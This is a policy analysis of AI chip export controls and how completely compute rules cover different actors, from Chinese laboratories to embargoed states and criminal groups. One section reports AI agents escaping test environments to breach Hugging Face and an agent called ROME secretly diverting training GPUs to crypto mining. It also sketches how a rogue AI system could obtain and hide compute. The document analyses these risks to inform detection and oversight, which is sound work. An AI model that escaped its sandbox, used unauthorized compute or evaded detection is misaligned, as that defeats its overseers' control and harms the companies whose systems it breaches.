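BIS can go further by putting an operator on the Entity List, which would also cut it off from American networking equipment and other parts. Fines and prosecution work against companies with staff, bank accounts or customers in the United States. The host government has the most effective tools against a local operator with none of these, because it controls the site's permits and power.

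These rules do little about the A100s, A800s, H800s and H20s already in China. BIS can forbid Nvidia to repair or replace them, but it can't inspect the buildings that house them, and Chinese law lets the owners sell the chips to one another.

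## Does partial coverage deny compute to a given actor?

Whether the rules deny compute to a particular actor depends on how much it could get compared with how much it needs, because the same chips can be nearly useless to one owner and more than enough for another.

### The reach-and-need test

An actor's reach is the compute it could obtain from all sources, whether or not a rule covers them. Each pool of chips contributes two amounts:

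reach = sum over all pools of (*U* × *a* + *C* × *l*)

*U* is the uncovered compute in the pool and *a* is the share of it that the actor could obtain. *C* is the covered compute and *l* is the share of it that leaks to the actor. A pool can be covered for one actor but not for another. For example, the remote access rule applies to large rentals by Chinese companies but not by Brazilian ones. Compute can leak when a state smuggles chips or when an AI system uses chips through a stolen account.

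Partial coverage prevents a use of compute if the actor can never get as much compute as the use requires. It delays the use rather than preventing it if the actor will be able to get enough later, or can do the same job on fewer chips over a longer time. If the actor can already get enough, coverage can at most raise the price.

The next table shows three levels of compute need. An H100 running for a year at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 1.25 × 10^22 operations. The costs are based on OpenAI's spending in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year. Its capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100e over the same period, so it averaged roughly 900,000 and paid about $18,000 per H100e for the year. Prices then rose by around 30% in early 2026, to about $23,000, and a small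 customer might pay more.

| Need | Operations in a year | Rental cost for a year | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 H100e | 9.4 × 10^24 | $17 million | Just under the remote access threshold |
| 30,000 H100e | 3.7 × 10^26 | $700 million | Enough to develop a strong Chinese model |
| 1 million H100e | 1.2 × 10^28 | $23 billion | Roughly Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 |

The first row deserves a check, because the remote access rule leaves this amount out. An H100 does 9.9 × 10^14 dense 16-bit operations per second, and a year has 3.15 × 10^7 seconds:

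750 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 9.4 × 10^24

That is close to the 1.0 × 10^25 operations that Tech Buzz China estimates for the final training run of LongCat 2.0, the model that Meituan says it trained on 50,000 Chinese chips. A company could repeat that run in about 13 months without crossing the threshold. But the final run may be a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a model, since developers also test designs and train smaller versions. At that share, the whole project would take more than five years on 750 H100s, and the model would be badly out of date by the end. Using 8-bit numbers could halve these times if the chips stayed equally busy.

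Running a finished model on 750 H100e is much more practical. Tech Buzz China cites a test in which a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300s, equivalent to about 180 H100e, processed 79 billion tokens (pieces of words) a day. At that rate, 750 H100e would process about 330 billion tokens a day, or 3–11% of Tech Buzz China's estimate of daily demand for DeepSeek's services. The test used short prompts and well-optimized software, so throughput would be lower in ordinary use.

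Applied to four actors, the test gives these results:

| Actor | 750 H100e | 30,000 H100e | 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading Chinese laboratory | Slightly higher price | Higher price | Delay |
| Small state under embargo | Higher price | Delay of years, less with Chinese help | Prevention |
| Criminal group or unknown company | Almost no effect | Little effect, though money and sellers' caution are barriers | Little effect, but almost nobody could pay |
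| AI system acting without authorization | Almost no effect | Depends on security and detection | Very unlikely for reasons other than coverage |

### A leading Chinese laboratory

About 4 million H100e were in China at the end of September 2026, and Chinese companies rented about 1.2 million abroad. No Chinese laboratory publishes its share, but if the largest could use 20% of each, it would have 800,000 H100e at home and 240,000 abroad, a total of 1.04 million. The 20% is a guess, and is somewhat high compared with OpenAI, which used 10–15% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. Under the lower estimate of 2.8 million H100e in China, the laboratory would have 560,000 at home.

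A company with a million H100e would have been among the world's leaders in 2025, but OpenAI has kept growing. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's compute to grow about fourfold again in 2026. That growth would have brought it to roughly 4.8 million H100e by the end of September, more than the estimate for all of China. This is only a projection, made in May from spending plans and forecasts of data center capacity.

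If OpenAI's compute grew steadily in 2025, it passed 1.04 million H100e around the end of August that year. On these assumptions, the Chinese laboratory is about 13 months behind in compute.

The remote access rule would widen the gap modestly. If it took away all the rented compute, the laboratory would drop from 1.04 million H100e to 800,000. At fourfold annual growth, the extra delay is:

12 months × log(1.04 ÷ 0.8) ÷ log 4 ≈ 2.3 months

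A laboratory that rented half its compute would be set back six months in the amount of compute it has, though a talented team can make up for some of that delay.

The gap in training is probably wider than these figures show. A GB300 is about five times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950DT in raw computing speed, but Tech Buzz China estimates that it does eight to ten times as much training work. Large training runs lose time when chips fail or wait for data from one another, and Huawei's systems lose more time this way. By that estimate, China's 1.5 million H100e of domestic chips would do the training work of roughly 750,000 to 940,000 H100e.

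#### What Chinese developers report

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July 2026 that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. That is around 10,000 H100e, or 1% of the compute assumed to be within reach of the largest Chinese laboratory. This figure excludes DeepSeek's Nvidia chips. Bloomberg reported that Liang was frustrated that the discussion had become public, which makes the leaked transcript of his remarks more credible.

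Tech Buzz China calculates that those 16,000 chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and do much of the work that follows a model's initial training. But DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for the most important training runs. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model.

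A Huawei executive has claimed that Chinese chip companies have largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei sells an alternative to the restricted chips, so it has a reason to say so. The claim is more convincing about what Chinese companies can build than about how much they can build. Meituan's training run suggests that a developer can train a very large model without Nvidia, but Huawei's expected output for 2026 is still less than 4% of Nvidia's.

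#### Enough for a strong model

A company needs much less compute if it doesn't have to match the American leaders, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows. Tech Buzz China estimates that the model's initial training took 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much training data it used, so the estimate uses LongCat's figure. Fifty thousand Ascend 950DTs could do this training in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on how well the chips worked together. The same number of GB300s could theoretically do it in five days.

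Tech Buzz China estimates that a whole project on that scale would need 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's 950-class chips for much of a year. That is about 25,000 to 50,000 H100e. Huawei's Horinger site alone holds 81,000, according to Epoch AI. Coverage can't deny China a model like Kimi K3. At most, it makes training slower and more expensive and leaves fewer chips for experiments and for serving customers.

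American licensing decisions could also change China's total computing power as much as smuggling has. The roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong nearly match the median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025. McGuire warned that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would have given it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

### A small state under embargo

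Country Group D:5 has 22 members, according to The Vanguard USA. Most of these countries have no AI chip industry, and little is public about the chips they hold. To apply the test, suppose one of them starts with no AI chips and no industry to make them.

The actor might rent up to 750 H100e abroad, the amount the remote access rule does not cover, though separate American sanctions make even this difficult for Iran or North Korea. It might also smuggle chips. Smugglers brought an estimated 480,000 H100e into China in 2025, and a flow one-hundredth that size would bring in 4,800 a year. Finally, it might get chips from China, where one percent of Huawei's expected output for 2026 would be about 8,800 H100e.

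| Sources available | After one year | Time to reach 30,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Renting and smuggling | 5,550 H100e | About 6 years |
| Renting, smuggling and Chinese deliveries | 14,350 H100e | A little over 2 years |

The two shares of 1% are illustrations. A determined government might smuggle several times as much, and one with little money might get nothing. But the table shows how much depends on the Chinese government. The risk of American sanctions does little to deter a government already under them from buying Huawei's chips. China's own chip shortage may be a better safeguard, since every chip sent abroad is one that Chinese companies can't use.

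Cost is also a barrier. At Colossus's cost per chip, 30,000 H100s would cost about $1 billion. Smugglers charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which would raise the total to $1.6–2.1 billion, not including buildings and electricity. A million H100s would cost at least $35 billion even without the smugglers' markup. Together, the rules' coverage, the cost and the visibility of such a purchase effectively prevent a small state from making it.

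By contrast, a purchase of 750 H100e would be normal in the market for smuggled chips. Vendors in China told journalists about orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes one seller who moved 4,800 chips that cost $180 million and resold for more than $230 million, or about $48,000 each. At that price, 750 chips would cost $36 million, compared with $27 million at Colossus's cost per chip.

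Whether a few hundred chips are enough depends on what the state wants to do. In the remote access rule, BIS lists dangers that include more effective weapons of mass destruction, coordinated cyber-espionage and disinformation. A state could attempt some of these by running models that others have trained and published. It would then need compute to run the models and perhaps adjust them, but not for the stage of training that uses the most compute.

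### A criminal group or an unknown company

The rules cover almost none of the rental market for a customer with no owner in a listed country. King's upper estimate of the compute available for rent at the end of 2025 was 9 million H100e. A group that needed 750 H100e would need 1/12,000 of that amount.

Customer checks would have to be nearly universal to keep the group out. If the companies that own 99% of this capacity refused every customer they couldn't identify, the remaining 1% would still contain 90,000 H100e, or 120 times what the group needs, though other customers would be using most of it. The group could also get by with less compute, such as one eight-chip H100 server, which would cost about $185,000 a year at the rate above. Many crimes bring in more than that.

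A check can help even if it can't keep every criminal out. It leaves a record for the police and gives the provider a reason to close an account if the provider later finds abuse. Most governments don't require such a check, so the result depends on each provider's policy.

A newly formed company that wanted 30,000 H100e would face stronger obstacles, mostly commercial ones. It would need about $700 million a year and would have to compete for scarce capacity. The provider could lose a lot of money if the customer failed to pay, so it would have its own reasons to ask who the customer is and where the money comes from.

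If the company had good answers, the US rules would not stop it. Its order might stand out to the provider but not in any national statistics. Epoch AI estimates that the five American developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, which leaves at least 8 million H100e for everybody else. The company's order of 30,000 H100e would be less than 0.4% of that remainder.

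No one could rent a million H100e quietly. The companies that can buy on this scale are well known, and their deals make the news. For example, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which holds about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. No criminal group could make a deal like this, with or without compute rules.

### An AI system acting without authorization

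Rules based on nationality can't identify an AI system even when everybody complies with them. If an AI system were running on an American bank's account, and a supplier asked the questions about customers that Jones Day describes, the correct answer would be that the customer is American.

#### Where the 2026 incidents began

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from OpenAI's own testing environments. They also got into the systems of other outside companies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of the testing environments. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said that outside advisers were checking its understanding of what the models had done inside its own network and at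 Hugging Face.

California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The state alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). Even if the claim is true, losing control of an agent in a test doesn't mean that the agent obtained outside computing power.

An agent called ROME is a more direct example of an AI system misusing chips. Its developers had given it computing capacity for training, and it diverted some to mining cryptocurrency without being asked. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* says the developers found out after Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic.

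In both incidents, the agents started on compute that their developers had provided, so an export license, an ownership check or a report on the number of chips would not have stopped either one. Security failed inside a company that was entitled to use the chips. For an AI system, the compute usually counted as safely controlled may be the easiest to reach, because the system is already running on it.

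If OpenAI had 4.8 million H100e in September, an intrusion that used just 0.1% of it would take 4,800 H100e, more than six times the remote access threshold. It might be hard to notice from total usage, though the company could detect it in other ways, as Alibaba Cloud did with ROME.

#### Getting compute outside the developer

An AI agent that can break out of a test is still far from operating independently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) identifies four capabilities an agent would need to copy itself in the outside world, including extracting its own weights, installing itself on new machines, and obtaining money or compute.

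An AI system might be able to buy compute for itself. Most people could learn to do this, so an AI system that could work as a reasonably good software engineer probably could too. It might earn or steal money and then pay for computing like any other customer. A human project of the same size needs employees, who can talk to the police or refuse to take part. An AI system could do most of the work itself, so investigators would have fewer people through whom to trace it.

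Scarcity is the first of several good replies. Rental prices rose in 2026 because companies with real products were competing for capacity. A rogue system would have to pay the same prices while hiding its identity and losing machines whenever somebody noticed it. It would struggle to grow on legal income unless it earned more per chip than those companies do. Income from crime would weaken this reply, but the crimes would also give the police a reason to look for the system.

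Payment and identity checks are the second obstacle. Authorities may find it hard to stop every fraud that could raise money, but they have a better chance of stopping the money from being spent on large amounts of compute, because that spending goes through companies that keep records and can cut off a customer at once. The checks would have to establish who really controls an account, which the nationality rules don't require and many customer checks don't achieve today.

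Large orders also attract attention. Renting eight chips is routine, but a new customer asking for 30,000 will have to deal with salespeople, credit checks and contracts. The system could use many small sources instead, but each would be another place where somebody might discover it, and small scattered groups of chips are poor at training large models.

The time until discovery puts a ceiling on how large the system could become. If it gained machines at a steady rate and lost each one after a typical period, its compute would level off at:

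compute held = amount gained per week × average number of weeks before removal

A system that gained 100 H100e a week and kept each for four weeks would level off at 400 H100e. If owners detected it sooner and cut the average to one week, it would level off at 100, with no change in which chips the rules cover. Faster detection can therefore limit this actor's compute as much as wider coverage can.

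These replies make it very unlikely that such a system could hold several percent of the world's chips, now more than a million H100e. Its share would probably shrink as production grew and owners guarded new chips more carefully. The replies are a much weaker case against it holding a few hundred H100e. Whether that amount would be dangerous depends on how capable the system is and what else it can gain access to.

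### How complete would coverage have to be?

We can turn the test around and ask what coverage would be enough. Suppose an actor could obtain 1% of all the compute that the rules leave out. With 40 million H100e in the world, the requirements are:

| Need | Minimum coverage, if nothing leaks | Maximum leak to this actor, if everything is covered |
|---|---|---|
| 750 H100e | 99.8% | 0.002% |
| 30,000 H100e | 92.5% | 0.08% |
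| 1 million H100e | None, since 1% of the world total is only 400,000 | 2.5% |

No system of rules now in force can meet the requirement in the first row. Leaving out a single site the size of Horinger would put coverage below the minimum. That minimum rises as the world adds chips. When the world has 100 million H100e, denying an actor 750 H100e will require coverage above 99.9%.

The calculation treats coverage as all or nothing, while supporters of the controls usually value them for making compute scarce and expensive. McGuire argues that China's compute shortage will get worse because its demand is growing exponentially. If he is right, even controls that let some compute through can keep hurting a company that has to keep pace.

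CNAS add that scarcity affects smaller users too. When a country has too few chips, extra imports free up capacity that harmful groups might use, even if the imported chips never reach those groups. This argument is plausible for a group that relies on leftover capacity, but weaker for a military laboratory, which a government could supply first even when chips are scarce.

The main counterargument is that companies adapt. Tech Buzz China thinks the restrictions slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but increasingly affect how they design their models and clusters more than whether they can build them. For example, LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only about 48 billion of them at a time. A model of the same size that used them all would have needed about 33 times as many operations. That comparison overstates the saving, because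 such a model would probably have been more capable.

Adaptation weakens the controls more when an actor needs to reach a fixed capability than when it needs to keep up with rivals. American companies can use the same kinds of designs on far more chips, so better methods alone won't help a Chinese laboratory catch up. But each improvement reduces the compute that anyone needs for a given result. If a task takes 30,000 H100e today and better methods cut that to 3,000, the embargoed state in the example could start within a year instead of waiting six, with no increase in its chip supply.

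## Ways to extend coverage to more countries

A government that wants to cover more countries can require licenses for chip sales worldwide, require technology that verifies where chips are, get cloud companies in allied countries to check their customers, or supply chips to countries that accept oversight in return. It can also seek an agreement with China. The United States wrote worldwide licensing into its regulations and then dropped it, and Congress is debating location checks. Deals that exchange chips for oversight exist mainly in the Gulf. Customer checks shared among allies and a treaty with China are still only proposals.

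### Licensing sales to every country

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to worldwide coverage. It required a US license for advanced chips going anywhere, then relaxed that requirement for countries the US government trusted. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, such as Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | Few restrictions |
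| 2 | Most of the world | About 50,000 H100s per country, or 100,000 if the government reached an agreement with the US; up to 320,000 for a company that met strict security requirements |
| 3 | China and other countries of concern | No advanced chips |

The law expressed the basic cap as 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). At the H100's 15,832 TPP, that gives:

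790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, at about 90,000 H100e, would have been well over this limit unless its operator had special approval.

The cap also had a gap, because a company in a tier 2 country could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license, and these chips didn't count toward the national limit. Thirty such companies in one country could have imported 51,000 H100s in a year, more than the cap allowed the whole country over three years. BIS would at least have had a list of these buyers, because exporters had to send it a certificate from each one.

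Large cloud companies from tier 1 countries could apply for a single authorization to build almost anywhere. They could put at most 25% of their computing power in countries outside tier 1, and at most 7% in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company with 2 million H100e could have placed up to 500,000 in tier 2 countries, including up to 140,000 in Malaysia.

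Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS announced that month that it wouldn't enforce the rule, after protests from industry and US allies. Nvidia was among the opponents, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). BIS promised a replacement but took 18 months to publish one. When it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, it kept an exception that lets manufacturers send chips abroad for production and storage.

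#### The March 2026 draft

In late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft that would have brought back worldwide licensing in a different form. The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* carries Reuters' account of the draft's thresholds:

- Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a license. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to run software that stops them from being linked into a cluster.
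- A foreign company that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from its government to the US government.
- An installation of up to 200,000 chips could also require visits from US export control officials.
- For 200,000 chips or more, the US might require the buyer's country to invest in American AI data centers or give security guarantees.

Tom's Hardware gives these sizes in Nvidia GB300s, so 1,000 chips would be about 2,500 H100 equivalents (H100e), and 200,000 chips would be about 500,000 H100e. Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the draft made no general exception for allies.

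Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, told Reuters that the draft could help the government tackle diversion. But he called its license requirements "overly broad" and worried that the administration wanted to use them as leverage over allies. The investment condition supports his concern, because a Japanese company's stake in a Texas data center would not help BIS find out who was using the company's chips in Osaka. The software condition is more relevant to security because it would make small installations much less useful for training, though a criminal group could still run a finished model on a single server.

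The department withdrew the draft on 13 March. A former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreements within the administration, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. The remote access rule that followed in November has a much narrower destination requirement.

### Location checks

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a message from a trusted server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the time the answer takes puts a limit on the distance:

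maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a request to a chip and gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away and can't be in China. A slow reply proves little, since network congestion can delay it. The owner of a smuggled chip can add delay but can't make the reply arrive sooner.

The method can still fail. Each chip needs a secret key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could use it in a small device in Malaysia that responds in place of a chip in Shanghai. A chip that is offline can't respond at all, so someone has to follow up with the owner to find out where it is.

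#### The Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill would require checks on exported chips. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's text lets the Commerce Department choose "periodic on-site audits" instead of electronic checks. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners can prepare for inspections they expect. The replica servers that inspectors allegedly saw in the Supermicro case support her objection.

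She also objects to the deadline, because Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If Commerce took the full year and the current growth trend continued, compute sold during that year, before the checks became compulsory, would make up about 60% of all compute in existence at the end of it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine.

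Nvidia has since announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This is evidence against the claim that location checks are infeasible, at least where the operator cooperates. It is still unknown how well they would work against an operator who wants to defeat them.

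#### Where the bill stands

Congress may pass the bill as part of the annual defense bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version already includes it, along with two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports, and the Match Act would press US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Lau and colleagues report that an updated Overwatch Act would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

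Support for chip restrictions grew in November as Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed came under scrutiny. House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, backed adding them to the final defense bill. As of mid-November the White House had given technical feedback but no endorsement. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). OpenAI has stopped pushing for controls on chips for China, according to aides and lobbyists quoted in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026).

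If the act passes, it should make physical smuggling harder. It won't affect rentals, because rented chips stay where they are supposed to be.

### Customer checks shared among allies

Allied governments could look for hidden tenants by requiring their cloud companies to run the same customer checks and compare the results. A shared register that listed customers by ultimate owner would expose a Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators to stay below the remote access threshold.

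The Diffusion Rule contained a weak version of this. According to Hogan Lovells, companies in tier 1 countries could buy chips without a license only if they promised not to rent them, without BIS's approval, to customers from outside tier 1 for training the largest closed models. If a single buyer's order exceeded 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, the exporter had to send the promise to BIS before shipping. When BIS rescinded the rule, it removed both the license exception and the required promise.

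No shared register seems to exist yet. Under the remote access rule, BIS expects Nvidia to keep records of the checks data centers run on their customers. Those records could be the closest thing to a shared register, though Nvidia has a strong interest in selling more chips.

The main concerns are privacy and confidentiality. Cloud companies don't want competitors to see who their customers are, and European data protection law would limit what they could share about individuals. A public agency could hold the register and tell companies only when a customer had crossed a threshold. Small providers would have the highest costs relative to their revenue. Large American providers would probably object less if their foreign rivals had to run the same checks.

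Nominee owners could still defeat the register, because the ten contracts would then appear to belong to ten unrelated customers.

### Chips in exchange for oversight

The US approvals for G42 and Humain show how a supply agreement works. The buyer gets chips and accepts security and reporting conditions that its own government doesn't impose.

These agreements may also include conditions unrelated to oversight. Recent licenses for chips going to the UAE required the country to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent at home, Tom's Hardware reports. If the US asked the same of other countries, their companies would need roughly twice as much money for each project. A requirement to keep customer records would cost them far less, and the records would provide much more information about who uses the chips.

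Host governments also have bargaining power, because they control permits and grid connections. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, uses a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center to estimate that a one-year delay in the United States would cost the project about $543 million. That is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. A government that can get a site running a year sooner could therefore ask for a lot in return.

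The paper suggests offering faster reviews to projects that use clean energy, invest in the grid or make tax commitments. A government could add customer records to those criteria. The paper also suggests that democracies fast-track each other's investments and adopt common standards for transparency and incident reporting. The goal is to keep most AI infrastructure in democratic countries, and better coverage would be a side benefit.

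The plan is also weaker in countries where data centers take longer to open. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening one takes about 22 months in the UAE, not counting delays from the war with Iran, 24 months in the United States, and two to three years in most of the other countries they studied. If a slow country adds conditions without shortening its approvals, developers may go to the Gulf instead. The European Union has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute, so conditions that apply only there would cover very little of it.

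### An agreement that includes China

None of these options lets other governments see the compute inside China, which is about 10% of the world's total. Seeing it would require an agreement with the Chinese government.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence for now, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that tracks AI chips and keeps clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips in monitored facilities. That limit equals two standard servers and is far below the thresholds in any current export rule, but a criminal group with one server would still be under it.

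Inspectors would have to check what each country declared. Satellite images can reveal sites such as Horinger, but estimates of all the compute in China range from 2.8 million to 6 million H100e. If China declared 3 million, no outsider could tell from today's data whether it had declared all of its chips or only half. Factory records would narrow the range, because so few companies make chips and memory. Owners of smuggled chips would have to admit to having them, so negotiators might need to offer an amnesty to get an honest count.

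China would probably want the United States to relax its export controls in return. This is hard to imagine while both parties in Congress are trying to tighten them. The dialogue on AI that the two governments announced in September 2026 gives them a place to start, but exchanging chip inventories would be a much larger step than talking about incidents.

### Would stricter rules push buyers to Huawei?

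Nvidia and other critics argue that more restrictions could leave the United States with less control. US rules apply to American technology, so a Malaysian data center full of Nvidia chips needs BIS's permission before it takes on a large Chinese tenant, but one full of Huawei chips doesn't. Each refused sale could therefore put a data center outside US rules, perhaps permanently, because its engineers would build their software around Huawei's products. American companies would also lose income that pays for research.

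*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), by a former congressman, compares AI chip controls to satellite export rules from his time in office. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts and marketing them as free of US restrictions. He sees the same thing happening with AI chips and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

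But Huawei shipped those chips inside China, where the government has also been restricting imports of Nvidia chips. The shipments show that Huawei can win customers at home but not that it can supply the rest of the world.

On the current trend, companies will sell about 30 million H100e worldwide in 2026. If 18% of that goes to countries other than the United States and China, those countries will buy about 5.4 million. Huawei is expected to produce 880,000 H100e that year, about a sixth of that amount, and China is short of chips. If Huawei exported a tenth of its output, it would supply 88,000 H100e, less than 2% of what these countries buy.

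Satellites are also a poor guide to how quickly foreign companies could do without American technology. A chip designer that wanted to avoid US rules would have to replace TSMC's factories, Korean memory and the machines used to make processors and memory. Buyers also have a legal reason for caution, because the Commerce Department said in guidance in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls, according to Nextgov.

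The argument is stronger for individual buyers. Replacing a cluster of 10,000 H100s would take about 20,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950PRs, less than 3% of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei could easily serve a few customers of that size, especially if the Chinese government wanted to win over their countries. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei could serve many more.

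Over the next few years, stricter rules are unlikely to move more than a small percentage of foreign demand to Huawei. Even that would matter to an embargoed state that needs only a few thousand chips. The risk of buyers switching also depends on whether the US refuses a sale or only attaches conditions. Buyers who can get Nvidia chips by accepting a location check have little reason to switch to Huawei's slower ones, but those refused a sale may take whatever Huawei offers.

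### Selling first and governing later

The opposite objection is that a government that sells chips widely first can't take them back when it later decides to regulate them. On the current growth trend, the compute sold worldwide rose from about 11 million H100e in May 2025 to 45 million in November 2026. If 18% of that increase went to countries other than the United States and China, they received about 6 million H100e while BIS was still working on a replacement for the Diffusion Rule.

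BIS can still require a license if a foreign owner sells those chips or takes on a large Chinese tenant. But the US can no longer add a reporting duty to a past sale without new legislation or the host government's help.

Supporters of wide sales can reply that most buyers will want new chips within a few years and will accept new terms to get them. This is true of a growing cloud company, but not of a chip owner whose needs stay the same.

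I find the second objection more persuasive for conditions that cost the buyer little.

Requiring customer records and location checks is unlikely to make buyers switch to Huawei, and these requirements are much harder to add after delivery, so the first contract should include them.

### How much each option would cover

To compare the options, suppose a customer wants to rent 1,000 H100e. Compute counts as covered here if a US, allied or treaty rule requires a license for the chips or a check on that customer. China's own identity rules don't count, because only the Chinese government can use the results. The calculation uses the earlier split of the world's compute: 72% in the United States, 9% abroad with US owners, 5% with other owners in countries where new chips need a license, 4% with other owners elsewhere, and 10% in China. It assumes owners bought all their chips under the rules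 in question.

| Option | Uncovered for a Chinese company | Uncovered for a new company with no Chinese owner |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in December 2026 | 82% | 95% |
| Location checks on exported chips | 82% | 95% |
| License for every export, without exceptions | 82% | 82% |
| Oversight agreements with every host country except China | 82% | 82% |
| Customer checks by all US and allied cloud companies | 10% | 10% |
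| The same checks plus an agreement with China | 0% on paper | 0% on paper |

In the first row, the remote access rule covers the 18% of compute outside the United States and China for the Chinese company, but only the 5% in the license countries for the new company. Licensing every export would add the other 13%, but it wouldn't affect data centers inside the United States. Host country agreements would add the same 13%.

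Customer checks have by far the largest effect because they can apply inside the United States. Of the 85 percentage points they add for the new company, 72 come from American data centers. Congress could cover those data centers without persuading any other country.

The checks would also apply to chips already in place, while a license requirement covers only new sales. A year after worldwide licensing began, about 60% of the world's compute would be new, so the gain in coverage would be about 8 points instead of 13, leaving 87% uncovered.

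Location checks affect leaks such as smuggling, so they don't change the percentages. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved 480,000 H100e into China in 2025, about 4% of the compute sold worldwide that year. If location checks had stopped half of that, China would have received 240,000 fewer H100e, equivalent to more than two and a half clusters the size of ByteDance's in Malaysia.

The table gives a customer check the same weight as a license, which overrates the check. If each provider's check missed one in ten hidden customers, a group that applied to ten providers would get through once on average, which is enough if the group needs only one server.
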